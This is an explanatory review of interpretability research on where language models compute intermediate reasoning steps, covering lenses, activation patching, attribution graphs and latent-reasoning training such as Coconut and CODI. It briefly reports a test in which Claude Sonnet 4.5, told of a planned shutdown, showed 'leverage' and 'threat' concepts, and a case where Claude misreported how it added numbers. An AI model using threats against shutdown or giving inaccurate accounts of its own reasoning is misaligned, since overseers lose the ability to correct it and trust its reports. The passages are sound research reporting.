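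All three lenses show single tokens, so a name like "John Lennon" comes out in pieces. A method called Patchscopes avoids this by copying the hidden state into a second prompt, which lists names with short descriptions ("Samsung: Samsung is a South Korean multinational corporation") and ends with a placeholder. The copied state replaces the placeholder's hidden state, and the model continues the text. If it describes John Lennon, the copied state evidently contained enough information to identify him. But that state also passes through more layers in the second prompt, which may finish a lookup that the original run had only begun.

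### Replacing a hidden state

A lens can reveal a number that the model never uses. Activation patching, which Brauer and colleagues applied to filler tokens, tests whether the model uses it. The experimenter runs the Tesla question, replaces one hidden state with the corresponding one from the same question about someone who died at 79, and measures how much more likely "gold" becomes. Repeating this for every layer and position maps where the difference between the two questions affects the answer.

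A patch can change the answer for different reasons in different layers, so a large effect doesn't by itself identify the step. In the lowest layer, a patch at "Tesla" changes the answer because it swaps the name. In a middle layer it may swap the age, and near the top it may swap the element. To isolate the age, we could take the replacement from an unrelated problem, such as "What is 100 minus the sum of 40 and 39?" A hidden state from that run may contain 79, but it has nothing to do with gold or anyone's death. If patching it in changed "radon" to "gold", it must have supplied the number. A failure would be weaker evidence, because the model may represent a sum and an age differently.

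Attention knockout tests whether information had to travel between two positions by blocking attention between them. Baherwani and colleagues used this kind of blocking on filler. Experimenters can limit the blocking to chosen layers.

### Mapping a whole computation

Patching one place at a time doesn't show how the steps connect. Researchers use attribution graphs to try to map the whole route from question to answer. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) drew such graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

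Individual neurons usually respond to many unrelated things, so the team trained a replacement for the model's feed-forward layers. The replacement has 30 million features, of which only a few are active at a time, and many represent a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the team keeps the original model's attention patterns and adds error terms that correct the replacement's mistakes. They then calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later ones, remove the weak contributions, and group related features by hand.

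The resulting graph describes the replacement model, so it is only a hypothesis about Claude. A group of features should count as a step only if it represents the intermediate result and connects the question to the answer, and if changing those features in the original model changes the answer as the graph predicts. An attribution graph is more informative than a patching map, but it still needs support from interventions.

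### Two lookups in one forward pass

In *Hopping Too Late*, Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) used Patchscopes on prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the bridge entity is John Lennon and the answer is Yoko Ono. They looked for Lennon at the token "Imagine", where the description of him ends, and for Ono at the final "is". They first removed questions that a model could answer without the song's name or without the word "performer". The figures below cover the remaining questions that the models answered correctly.

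| Model (layers) | Bridge entity found where its description ends | Average first layer | Answer found at the last token | Average first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B (32) | 56% | 8.9 | 73% | 16.2 |
| Llama 2 13B (40) | 49% | 7.7 | 71% | 16.9 |
| Llama 3 8B (32) | 46% | 8.9 | 74% | 13.5 |
| Llama 3 70B (80) | 63% | 27.1 | 86% | 30.7 |
| Pythia 6.9B (32) | 75% | 5.4 | 80% | 14.1 |
| Pythia 12B (36) | 73% | 5.0 | 77% | 13.5 |

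In every model, the bridge entity appeared in lower layers than the answer. Attention then has to carry information from "Imagine" to "is". Biran and colleagues looked for this transfer with three methods. One was attention knockout, applied to seven layers at a time, and the other two tried to read the bridge entity at the last token. At least one method detected the transfer in 78 to 97% of correct cases, mostly in the middle layers.

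The order is less clear at the last token. In three of the six models, the answer became readable there earlier, on average, than the bridge entity. The two averages cover different sets of questions, so they don't show that these models retrieved Ono before Lennon. Perhaps the information that reaches the last token identifies Lennon less explicitly, or the second lookup may have happened while the model was processing the Patchscopes prompt.

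Biran and colleagues also examined questions where the model knew both facts but failed to combine them. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) had already studied the two hops separately, with prompts such as one about the mother of the singer of "Superstition". According to *Opening the Black Box*, the Llama 2 models in that work reliably recalled the bridge entity but often failed to use it. Biran and colleagues suggest that the model finds the bridge entity too late, when the remaining layers no longer hold the second fact. Their direct evidence for lateness is modest, since the bridge entity appeared later in failed cases in four of the six models, and in one of those by only a fifth of a layer.

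Their stronger evidence comes from an intervention they call back-patching. They record a hidden state from a higher layer, put it into a lower layer at the same position, and rerun the rest of the pass, so the model can use its lower layers again. For 32 to 66% of the questions the model had answered incorrectly, depending on the model and the position, at least one choice of layers produced the right answer.

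This is a generous way to count, because a 32-layer model has 496 pairs of a higher and a lower layer, and success with any one pair was enough. Under the same rule, it is unsurprising that every question the models already got right stayed right, since some of the patches probably changed very little. A fair comparison would try equally many patches with unrelated hidden states. Still, in Llama 2 13B, patches at the last token worked best when they moved a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts. Back-patching is in effect a single loop, so these results also fit Zhang and colleagues' finding that looped layers help a model look up a second fact.

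### The capital of the state containing Dallas

Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". In the attribution graph, features for Dallas activate features for Texas. The word "capital" activates features that make the model more likely to name a capital, and these combine with the Texas features to raise the probability of "Austin".

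The team then tested the graph on the original model. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When the team suppressed the features for naming a capital, the model's completions were no longer capitals. When the team suppressed the Texas features and activated the California features it had found with the same prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento".

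The swap is good evidence that the model can use an internal representation of Texas to reach Austin. But the graph also contains direct connections from Dallas to Austin, the kind of shortcut that SOCRATES was built to exclude, and both routes operate in the same forward pass. The swap doesn't show how much each contributed to the original answer, because strongly activating California can override a shortcut that normally contributes to the answer. Changing a written "86" to "79" has the same limitation. So even for this one prompt, we can't simply classify the answer as computed or remembered.

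### Adding 36 and 59

In the graph for 36 + 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku uses two parallel paths, whereas people usually add the ones, carry 1 and add the tens. One path works with approximate sizes and arrives at a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that path, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activate a feature that acts like an entry in an addition table and favours a sum ending in 5. Together, the two results give 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

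Lindsey and colleagues identified these features partly by recording their activity on all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The feature for adding 6 and 9 was also active in text that contains no explicit sum, such as a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, whose first volume appeared in 1960. Predicting the year means adding 36 to 1959, which gives 1995. When the team replaced the feature with the one for adding 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998. So the feature performs a step that the model can reuse, which a memorised answer to 36 + 59 would not explain.

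After the model answered 95 in one word, the team asked how it got the result. It wrote that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1, and added the tens. The graph for the one-word answer contained the same approximate and last-digit paths as before, but showed no carrying. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to explain addition from people's explanations in its training text, and learned to add by a separate process.

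This is a clear mismatch, but the model wrote the explanation after the answer, so the explanation can't have helped produce it. The experiment shows that a model can misreport a step it took internally, but not whether a model follows steps it writes before the answer. A model that writes "6 + 9 = 15, carry 1" first may well use the written 1.

*Opening the Black Box* cites a 2025 paper by Nikankin and colleagues that reaches a similar conclusion about arithmetic in general. They describe a "bag of heuristics", in which many simple detectors each favour some answers and no single algorithm runs from start to finish. If so, there may be no step where the model carries the 1, and therefore no layer where it happens. Kang and colleagues' written sums add hundreds, tens and ones in turn, but the model may also have no matching internal steps in that order.

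Longer calculations do show an order. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the problem (4 + 17) × 2 + 7 and applied the J-lens at the last token. The intermediate results are 21 and 42, and the answer is 49. None of these numbers appeared in the first third of the layers. They then rose in the lens's ranking together, but 21 reached first place about 71% of the way through the model, 42 at about 79%, and 49 only in the final layers. In activation patching, the numbers affected the answer at the same depths. So the operations may each combine parallel heuristics yet still follow one another through the layers.

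### Intermediate results that the model could put into words

Gurnee and colleagues' main claim is that Claude models do much of their flexible reasoning with hidden representations that the models could also express as words. The paper's title compares these representations to the global workspace, a proposed store in the human brain that many specialised processes can read. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduces the comparison by contrasting a plan we can describe with our unconscious control of posture. The experiments are more relevant than this comparison to where steps happen.

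The J-lens assigns each token a direction in the hidden state. Researchers can replace one concept with another by swapping the hidden state's components along two of these directions and leaving the rest unchanged. Asked for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, the model normally answers 8. When "spider" was replaced with "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 two-hop prompts, such swaps made the expected new answer the most likely one 54% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

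Swapping the animals took effect in earlier layers than swapping "8" for "6", by a median of about 17% of the model's depth. If the animal swap worked only because the direction for "ant" already contained some "6", both swaps should have taken effect in the same layers. The model therefore used the animal before it had the number of legs. The result also makes it less likely that the California swap worked only because its features already favoured "Sacramento", though that experiment used a different model and method.

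If a hidden state contains a bridge entity, the same swap should work whatever the question asks about that entity. The team replaced France with China in questions about its capital, its language and its continent, and the model gave China's in each case. Over 192 trials with countries, months, animals and number words, 76 swaps worked, and 101 worked at double strength. Swaps worked most often for countries and least often for number words. Either the model handles small numbers in some other way, or its representation of them doesn't line up with the directions for the number tokens. The bridge entity in the Tesla question is also a number, so a failed swap of 86 for 79 would be weak evidence that the model had not computed 86.

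In another experiment, on 90 two-hop prompts, the team built a representation of each bridge entity by averaging hidden states from other prompts that implied it. They split this representation into a part that a few J-lens directions could express and a remainder. The expressible part accounted for only 10 to 15% of the variation, but swapping it changed the answer as expected in 61% of trials. Swapping the remainder did so in 28% of trials, and in only 6% when the team held the expressible part fixed. The model may therefore make little use of most of what a probe can read about an intermediate result.

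Some steps don't appear in the J-lens. When a model continues a passage with lines of even width, it must keep track of how many characters the current line has. No numbers appeared in the J-lens during this task, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line breaks. When Gurnee and colleagues asked the model for the length of the line, numbers appeared, and the same swap changed the answer from 46 to 65. They conclude that models do routine processing outside the representations the J-lens shows, and use those representations when a task requires an intermediate result for a new purpose. They can't yet predict which tasks will need these representations.

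The lens also shows that a step can take place at an unrelated token. In one test, the model had to compute 3² − 2 silently while copying a sentence about an old painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "nine" and then, in higher layers, "seven", while the top layers held the next piece of the word being copied. Similarly, Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku activated features for candidate rhymes such as "rabbit" at the line break, before it began the second line of a couplet. Interfering with those features changed the rhyme only when done at the line break. This spare capacity is limited. Gurnee and colleagues found that a model had trouble with a multi-step sum while also concentrating on another concept.

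### When the model writes the steps

*Opening the Black Box* collects evidence on how later forward passes use a written result. In 2024, Cabannes and colleagues described iteration heads. Each layer has several attention heads, which can attend to different positions. An iteration head attends to the model's most recently written result. In a counting task, for example, it attends to "Step 4" while the model produces "Step 5".

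In a 2025 paper on state tracking with a chain of thought, another Zhang and colleagues found neurons in later feed-forward layers that correspond to particular states of the problem. For the five boxes, such neurons would respond to an arrangement like BACDE. Rai and Yao (2024) found neurons in Llama 2 that hold partial results, including carried digits.

These findings suggest that training can arrive at something like the state-tracking construction in Merrill and Sabharwal's proof.

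But trained models don't rely on the written state alone. The state neurons that Zhang and colleagues found kept working when some written steps were noisy or missing, so the model must have recovered the state from other text or from its hidden states. Dutta and colleagues (2024) studied Llama 2 on chains of statements about categories. Some attention heads in the lower layers moved information from one category to the next, following the written steps. Meanwhile, other parts of the model worked toward an answer directly from the question, and the two routes merged in later layers.

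Attention knockout could test whether the model uses the number it wrote. We could let the model write "Tesla died at 86" and then block later positions from attending to the number and to any token that might have copied information from it. If the model could no longer produce "radon", it had probably been using the written number. Unlike changing "86" to "79", this doesn't introduce a wrong number that the model might detect. As in the filler experiments, we would need a control, such as blocking an equally recent but irrelevant word.

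Gurnee and colleagues provide some causal evidence that writing replaces internal storage. They removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position in a band of layers in Sonnet 4.5. This hardly affected MMLU accuracy, but the heaviest version of the intervention reduced accuracy on two-hop questions almost to zero. On GSM8K, the removal harmed direct answers much more than written solutions. They infer that a model relies less on holding intermediate results internally when it writes them down.

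This is plausible, but the comparison favours written solutions. The team left in place the directions for the ten tokens that the intact model was most likely to write next, because removing them could simply stop it from writing its next word. The direction for "48" is therefore kept when the model is about to write "48" as an intermediate result. If the model must answer immediately, "48" is unlikely to be among those ten tokens, so the procedure can remove its direction. Some of the advantage of written solutions may come from this exemption and not from the model reading the written number back.

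Bharadwaj (2024) replaced written steps with placeholders and found that the deeper layers still represented the missing steps, which a logit lens could recover. Filler adds no serial depth, so the recovered steps must all have fitted within the model's layers. Yet the survey *Opening the Black Box* concludes more broadly from such results that extra tokens provide the depth a model needs, regardless of their content.

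Attribution graphs are weakest at explaining why information moves from one token to another. According to a post on Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, each feature in the replacement model reads and writes at a single position, so only attention carries information between positions, and the original graphs take attention as given. Such a graph might show that a written "86" contributed to "radon", but not why the model attended to 86 rather than to the year of Tesla's birth. The post describes an extension of the method that also traces attention, but leaves many questions about attention open.

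### Steps that the tools miss

Lindsey and colleagues got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and published the successes. Even in those cases, they say, the graphs captured a small fraction of the mechanism. The Dallas example therefore shows that Claude 3.5 Haiku can take two steps in a forward pass, but not how often it does. The two-hop swaps by Gurnee and colleagues are better evidence of frequency because they come with a failure rate, although the 50 prompts were of a kind that suited the method.

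Backup mechanisms make negative results hard to interpret. On nearly every prompt that Lindsey and colleagues studied, the model used several mechanisms in parallel. If an experimenter suppresses one and the answer stays the same, another may have taken over. To find out, the experimenter would have to suppress them separately and then together. Interventions can also push a model into states it never normally reaches. For example, Lindsey and colleagues suppress features by setting them to a negative multiple of their usual value, which goes further than setting them to zero.

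The largest gap in the research is long reasoning. *Opening the Black Box* criticizes research on these mechanisms for relying heavily on toy models and synthetic tasks, and the experiments on commercial models mostly involve short prompts with short answers. Gurnee and colleagues applied the J-lens to longer transcripts. In a test where Sonnet 4.5 learned that an executive planned to shut it down, words such as "leverage" and "threat" appeared in the lens before the model began its response. This shows which concepts were present but not how one led to the next, because the lens produces a list of words without the relations between them.

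Patching every hidden state in a 10,000-token chain of thought would take 600,000 runs in a 60-layer model. The J-lens needs only one matrix multiplication per layer at each position, so researchers could use it to choose likely places and patch only those. But they would miss any step that never appears in the lens, such as the count of characters in a line.

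## Can training move steps out of the text and into the model?

Further training may let a model solve problems without writing out the steps it previously needed. Researchers have tried training models to do those steps within the forward passes that read the question and write the answer. They have also tried letting models take extra steps using hidden vectors instead of words.

### Removing the written steps one token at a time

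Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, introduced a method they call stepwise internalisation. They first train a model on full written solutions. For 12 × 34, the solution gives 48 (12 × 4) and 360 (12 × 30) before the answer, 408, with the digits of every number in reverse order. They then delete the first token of the solution from the training examples, train the model further, delete the next token, and continue until only the question and the answer remain. If $x$ is the question, $z_1, \ldots, z_m$ are the solution's tokens and $y$ is the answer, the quantity that training minimises after $s$ deletions is

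$$-\log P_\theta(y, z_{s+1}, \ldots, z_m \mid x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. Once $s$ reaches $m$, this is ordinary training on questions and answers. The difference is that the weights start from a model that can already multiply in writing.

The table shows how often GPT-2 Small, which has 117 million parameters, multiplied two numbers of equal length correctly.

| Training | 4 digits | 5 digits | 7 digits | 9 digits |
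|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 29% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Stepwise internalisation | 100% | 95% | 95% | 99% |
| Full solutions, which the model also writes in the test | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The written solution to a nine-digit problem takes 246 tokens, and the model ran 11 times as fast without it. At the time, GPT-4 solved only 4% of the four-digit problems directly, and none of the nine-digit ones even with written steps. Mistral 7B solved 51% of GSM8K's school maths problems without written steps, compared with 38% after training on answers alone and 68% when it wrote out its working. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, since GPT-6 Astra gets 97% of similar problems right when it answers immediately.

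Multiplication is in TC0, so a network of fixed depth can in principle do it. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) found that a two-layer transformer solved every four-digit problem after stepwise internalisation, but fewer than 1% after training on answers alone. A 12-layer model trained on answers alone did no better. Training on answers alone failed because it didn't find a method that works.

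They also worked out how the successful model multiplies. Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from the ones. Each digit $c_k$ of the answer, and the carry $r_k$ to the next one, come from a total $t_k$:

$$t_k = r_{k-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{k} a_i\,b_{k-i}, \qquad r_k = \lfloor t_k / 10 \rfloor, \qquad c_k = t_k - 10\,r_k$$

There is no carry into the first total, and missing digits count as zero. For 12 × 34, $t_0$ is 2 × 4 = 8, so the last digit is 8. Then $t_1$ is 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the next digit is 0 and the carry is 1. Finally, $t_2$ is 1 × 3 plus the carry, or 4. In the two-layer model, the first layer combines pairs of digits and stores the products at various token positions. The second layer collects the products used to compute the next digit of the answer.

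So the model learned a different method instead of running through the written solution silently. The written solution multiplies the whole first number by each digit of the second and keeps a running total, while the model handles many pairs of digits in parallel, similar to how models use filler positions. The model also writes its answer one digit at a time, starting with the ones digit, so it runs many forward passes while writing a long product.

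Bai and colleagues also got a model to multiply by training it to predict the running sum behind each digit, without any written steps. They argue that models usually fail because it is hard to learn to combine digits that are far apart. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) replies that the digits are far apart only because a transformer reads the numbers as a single line. In a two-dimensional grid of digit products, every step involves only neighbouring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

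Stepwise internalisation has had mixed results. GPT-2 Small couldn't internalise all the steps of 11-digit multiplication, but its accuracy stayed above 70% when it wrote out only some of them. In *CODI*, Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025) tried the method on Llama 3.2 1B, which then scored 19.0% on GSM8K, compared with 30.9% after training on answers alone. When they trained GPT-2 on solutions written in ordinary sentences instead of bare equations, it scored only 3.2%.

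Meanwhile, commercial developers were teaching models to write more. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem several times, and training makes the tokens in the better attempts more likely. A longer attempt leaves more room for intermediate results and corrections, so if longer attempts succeed more often, the model learns to write at length. Many leading reasoning models now produce thousands of tokens per question, according to Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*

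### Hidden vectors in place of written steps

*Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced Coconut, a method that turns an ordinary model into a latent reasoning model, which feeds its top-layer hidden state back in as input in place of a token. Training follows a schedule like Deng and colleagues', except that one or two hidden vectors replace each written step removed. For maths problems, the trained model generates six hidden vectors and then writes its answer.

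This differs from fitting more steps into one pass, because each vector adds another run through all the layers. With six vectors, the model makes seven passes in a row before the first token of its answer. The steps are still embedded, because no token carries their results.

Shen and colleagues' method, CODI, also feeds vectors back but has no gradual schedule. The same model learns two tasks at once. As the teacher, it writes out the solution and the answer, and as the student, it produces six vectors and then the answer. Training minimises a weighted sum of three terms. The first two penalise errors in the text of each task. The third pulls the student's hidden states towards the teacher's at every layer, but only at one token, the colon in "The answer is:". By that point, the teacher's hidden states reflect the solution it has just written. Shen and colleagues left the last step out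 of the written solutions. Otherwise, the teacher could copy the answer from that step, and its hidden states would contain less of the reasoning.

GPT-2 scored 43.7% on GSM8K when trained with CODI, 44.1% when it wrote out its steps, and 19.1% when trained only on answers. For Llama 3.2 1B, the corresponding scores were 55.6%, 61.6% and 30.9%. *SIM-CoT* (2025) makes this kind of training more stable by adding training signals for individual latent steps.

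### Gains that remain without the vectors

Hao and colleagues' own control experiments raise doubts about how much the vectors contribute. They tested GPT-2 on GSM8K and on ProsQA, a set of puzzles with invented categories. A puzzle might include the statements that Tom is a bompus, every bompus is a wumpus and every wumpus is a zhorpus, among many irrelevant ones. The model has to work out that Tom is a zhorpus.

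| Training | GSM8K | ProsQA |
|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 16.5% | 76.7% |
| Written solutions, which the model also writes in the test | 42.9% | 77.5% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 97.0% |
| Coconut's schedule, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's schedule, with nothing in place of the steps | 21.6% | 95.5% |
| Six vectors, without the gradual schedule | 14.4% | 76.1% |

A pause token is filler that the model learns to use in training. On ProsQA, the models did almost as well with pause tokens or nothing in place of the vectors, so nearly all of Coconut's 20-point gain came from the training schedule. On GSM8K, models scored about ten points higher with the vectors than with pause tokens. But without the training schedule, the vectors didn't help on either test.

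Hao and colleagues nevertheless argue that the vectors let the model search several paths at once. To see what a vector contained, they made the model continue in words after it and measured the probability of each category it might name next. In one puzzle, the most likely category after the first vector had a probability of 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to a category on a different path. They compare this to breadth-first search, which explores all the paths one step at a time instead of following one path to its end.

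Later tests count against this interpretation. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained Coconut and CODI models from GPT-2 and Llama 3.2 1B, then cut off the sequence of vectors early and made the models answer. On ProsQA and a simpler set of logic puzzles, the models almost always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that wrote out their steps needed between 47% and 98% of them on average before their answer stopped changing. The latent models may still search while they process the question, but the vectors can't be essential to that search.

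Aswal, Ferraz and colleagues (2026), in *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, looked for the same signs of search in a GPT-2 model trained on Coconut's schedule with pause tokens. This model can't feed hidden states back to itself, yet the probabilities of the candidate categories changed in much the same way as in Coconut. The pattern therefore isn't evidence that feeding hidden states back produces a search.

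### One set of weights, three ways to answer

With Llama 3.2 1B, CODI scored 24.7 points higher than a model trained to answer directly, without seeing written solutions. CODI's model did learn from written solutions, so it may simply have become better at maths. If so, it might do just as well without its vectors.

In December 2025, a team of interpretability researchers designed a better comparison by training a single CODI model to answer immediately, write its steps first, or use six vectors first, depending on a marker in the prompt. All three modes share the same weights, so anything the model has learned from the written solutions is also available when it answers immediately. The difference in accuracy between answering immediately and using the vectors first therefore comes from the extra passes when answering. The model has also practised answering without the vectors, which isn't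 true when an experimenter removes them from a finished model.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe repeated the experiment with both methods and both base models. These are the scores on GSM8K:

| Model | Direct | Latent | Written |
|---|---|---|---|
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B (first experiment) | 36.7% | 41.6% | 42.1% |
| CODI, Llama 3.2 1B (repeat) | 36.1% | 33.7% | 53.6% |
| CODI, GPT-2 | 27.8% | 33.7% | 37.2% |
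| Coconut, Llama 3.2 1B | 29.2% | 30.1% | 59.4% |
| Coconut, GPT-2 | 22.4% | 22.1% | 41.3% |

The vectors' effect ranged from a loss of 2.4 points to a gain of 5.9. On the logic puzzles, it never exceeded 0.4 points in either direction. In the first experiment, the vectors added nearly 16 points on another set of multi-step arithmetic problems.

These results don't show that better weights explain all of CODI's original lead. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's Llama model scored 56.0% with vectors when trained without a direct mode, but only 33.7% when trained on all three modes together. The direct mode of the jointly trained model scored 36.1%. Learning to answer immediately may have made the model rely less on its vectors, or the three tasks may have competed for a small model's capacity. The comparison separates the effect of weights from that of computation only within the jointly trained model,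 which may not work the same way as the original.

Removing the vectors from a finished model probably overstates their contribution, whereas the shared-weights comparison may understate it. When Aswal and colleagues removed them from a GPT-2 model trained with CODI, its GSM8K score fell from 41.8% to 25.6%. The score of one trained with Coconut fell from 35.7% to 7.7%, well below what GPT-2 achieves after training on answers alone. Such a low score suggests that the removal disrupted the model as well as taking away useful computation.

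In one of their tests, however, removing the vectors raised the score, from 30.8% to 39.1%. The model was a version of Coconut whose training sometimes jumped to a different stage of the schedule. A likely reason for the rise is that the schedule's first stage consists of full written solutions. With no vectors in its input, the model may have gone back to writing its steps, in which case this test compared latent reasoning with written reasoning.

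### Reading the vectors

Hidden vectors can contain recognisable steps. The researchers who designed the shared-weights comparison gave their model problems such as this one: a team starts with 3 members and recruits 5 more, and then each member recruits 2 additional people. The intermediate results are 8 members and 16 recruits, and the answer is 24. Using the logit lens, they found the first intermediate result in the third of the six vectors and the second in the fifth.

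They then used activation patching to test whether the model depended on these vectors. Replacing the third or fifth vector with an average from other problems made no difference if those problems had the same intermediate value, but lowered accuracy if they had a different one. Putting a different value into the fifth vector often changed the answer to the one that followed from that value, though in fewer than half of cases. The rest of the prompt still pointed to the original answer, which the model could partly work out from the question alone.

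Dilgren and Wiegreffe searched for complete solutions on a larger scale. For each GSM8K problem, they listed the ten most likely tokens at every vector and checked whether the numbers in a known solution appeared there in a possible order. In one example, Carmen spends 10 minutes on each of 3 crosswords and 5 minutes on each of 8 sudokus. The vectors of a Coconut model showed 30, then 40, then 70. Across the four models, the search found an expected solution for 65% to 93% of the problems that the model answered correctly. Solutions taken from unrelated problems turned up at most 8% of the time, so chance alone doesn't explain the matches.

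The 65% to 93% range counts a number as found if it appears in the question, even when no vector shows it. This is reasonable because the model can reread the question, but it means the vectors often hold only the intermediate results. When the numbers had to appear in the vectors themselves, the rate was 65% for Coconut with GPT-2 and between 8% and 17% for the other three models.

The search still found a correct solution for 24% to 36% of the problems the models got wrong, so a correct solution in the vectors doesn't guarantee that the model uses it. Aswal and colleagues found intermediate results more often at the pause-token model's pause tokens than in CODI's vectors. Finding a result at a position shows that the model had calculated it by that point, but not that the calculation needed a vector from an earlier step.

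### Changing one vector at a time

If each vector held one step of a written solution, removing one should mainly affect the next step. Li, Bai and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* by setting single vectors to zero in Coconut and CODI models with up to 4 billion parameters. This changed 10 to 20% or more of the answers on GSM8K in several models, but mostly fewer than 10% on commonsense questions. The effect was often largest for vectors in the middle of the sequence.

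They also measured how far a change at one step affected the model's predictions at later steps. In written solutions, the influence mostly passed from each step to the next. In the latent models, it often skipped steps, and in Coconut it frequently went straight from an early vector to the last. So even where the vectors matter, they don't form a step-by-step chain like the one in the training solutions. Stronger models changed their answers less often, perhaps because they can work out more from the question alone.

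Chang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking the Black Box of Latent Reasoning*, studied models with up to 8 billion parameters and reach a more favourable conclusion, that the vectors are faithful, compressed versions of reasoning steps. A linear transformation could closely match the vectors to the hidden states of a model that wrote its steps. Small edits that pushed an early vector towards a particular answer changed the model's answer in 21.5% to 24.1% of cases.

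These edits show that the vectors can influence the answer. But removing all the vectors changed only 10.7% of answers, so the models rarely needed them. Replacing the whole sequence of vectors with one from another problem changed 2.5% of answers, while doing the same with written solutions changed 95%. Chang and colleagues emphasise that the replacement vectors tended to shift the probabilities towards the other problem's answer, which they describe as the transfer of a plan. Even so, the gap between 2.5% and 95% suggests that written steps controlled the answer far more than the vectors did.

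### Credit to the weights

*The Weight of Silence* reaches a stronger conclusion from chess. The language model Qwen3-14B first learned to write a five-part explanation before each move. Further training replaced the first two parts with four hidden vectors. Reinforcement learning then raised the share of legal moves from 48% to 61% on 100 test positions.

To test whether the vectors contributed, the study replaced them with random noise or with the same vector for every board. Neither change lowered the share of legal moves, before or after reinforcement learning. Removing the vectors lowered it by four percentage points before reinforcement learning and one point after. Replacing them with zeros cut the share to 1% before and 9% after, but the models had never received such an input. The study concludes that training improved the weights and that the model didn't use its vectors to reason.

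This is good evidence that the content of the vectors didn't matter to this model. It is weaker evidence about latent reasoning in general, because the model still wrote the other three parts of its explanation before choosing a move and could have done its reasoning there. The model also found the best move only 9 to 10% of the time, about as often as choosing legal moves at random would, so there may have been little reasoning for the vectors to carry.

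The gain in legal moves is unusual. The study cites two earlier attempts to apply reinforcement learning to models with hidden steps, and neither improved accuracy significantly. One explanation is that the usual method makes tokens that lead to success more likely, and hidden vectors contain no tokens. If so, the method used to train commercial models to write longer reasoning can't easily be used to train a model to reason in vectors.

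### From small models to large ones

Most of these experiments used GPT-2 or models with about a billion parameters, usually with six vectors. They can't establish that a large latent reasoning model would also make little use of its vectors, or that people could read its reasoning. Coconut and CODI learn from written solutions, which may be why their vectors contain familiar intermediate results. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same tools may fail on a model that learns latent reasoning during pretraining.

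A higher no-CoT score in a large model isn't evidence by itself of a longer hidden computation, because better training can also raise the score. Stepwise internalisation improved direct answers without adding layers, and most of Coconut's gain on logic puzzles came from its training schedule. GPT-6 Astra's gains could likewise have come partly from better training.

A test of latent reasoning should also use problems that require the extra passes. ProsQA evidently doesn't, since GPT-2 can solve almost all of it in the direct mode after suitable training. Tracking five boxes through a list of swaps would be better, because the list can be made too long for one pass to handle. If a model with shared weights succeeded on long lists with vectors and failed without them, the vectors would have to be contributing to the computation.

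Early evidence from a similar task is not encouraging for small models. Liang and Pan (2026), whose work Dilgren and Wiegreffe summarise, gave a CODI model chains of calculations in which each step used the previous result. The intermediate results appeared in its hidden states for chains of one or two steps. In longer chains, the middle results were missing, and the model did the last step only when it produced the answer.
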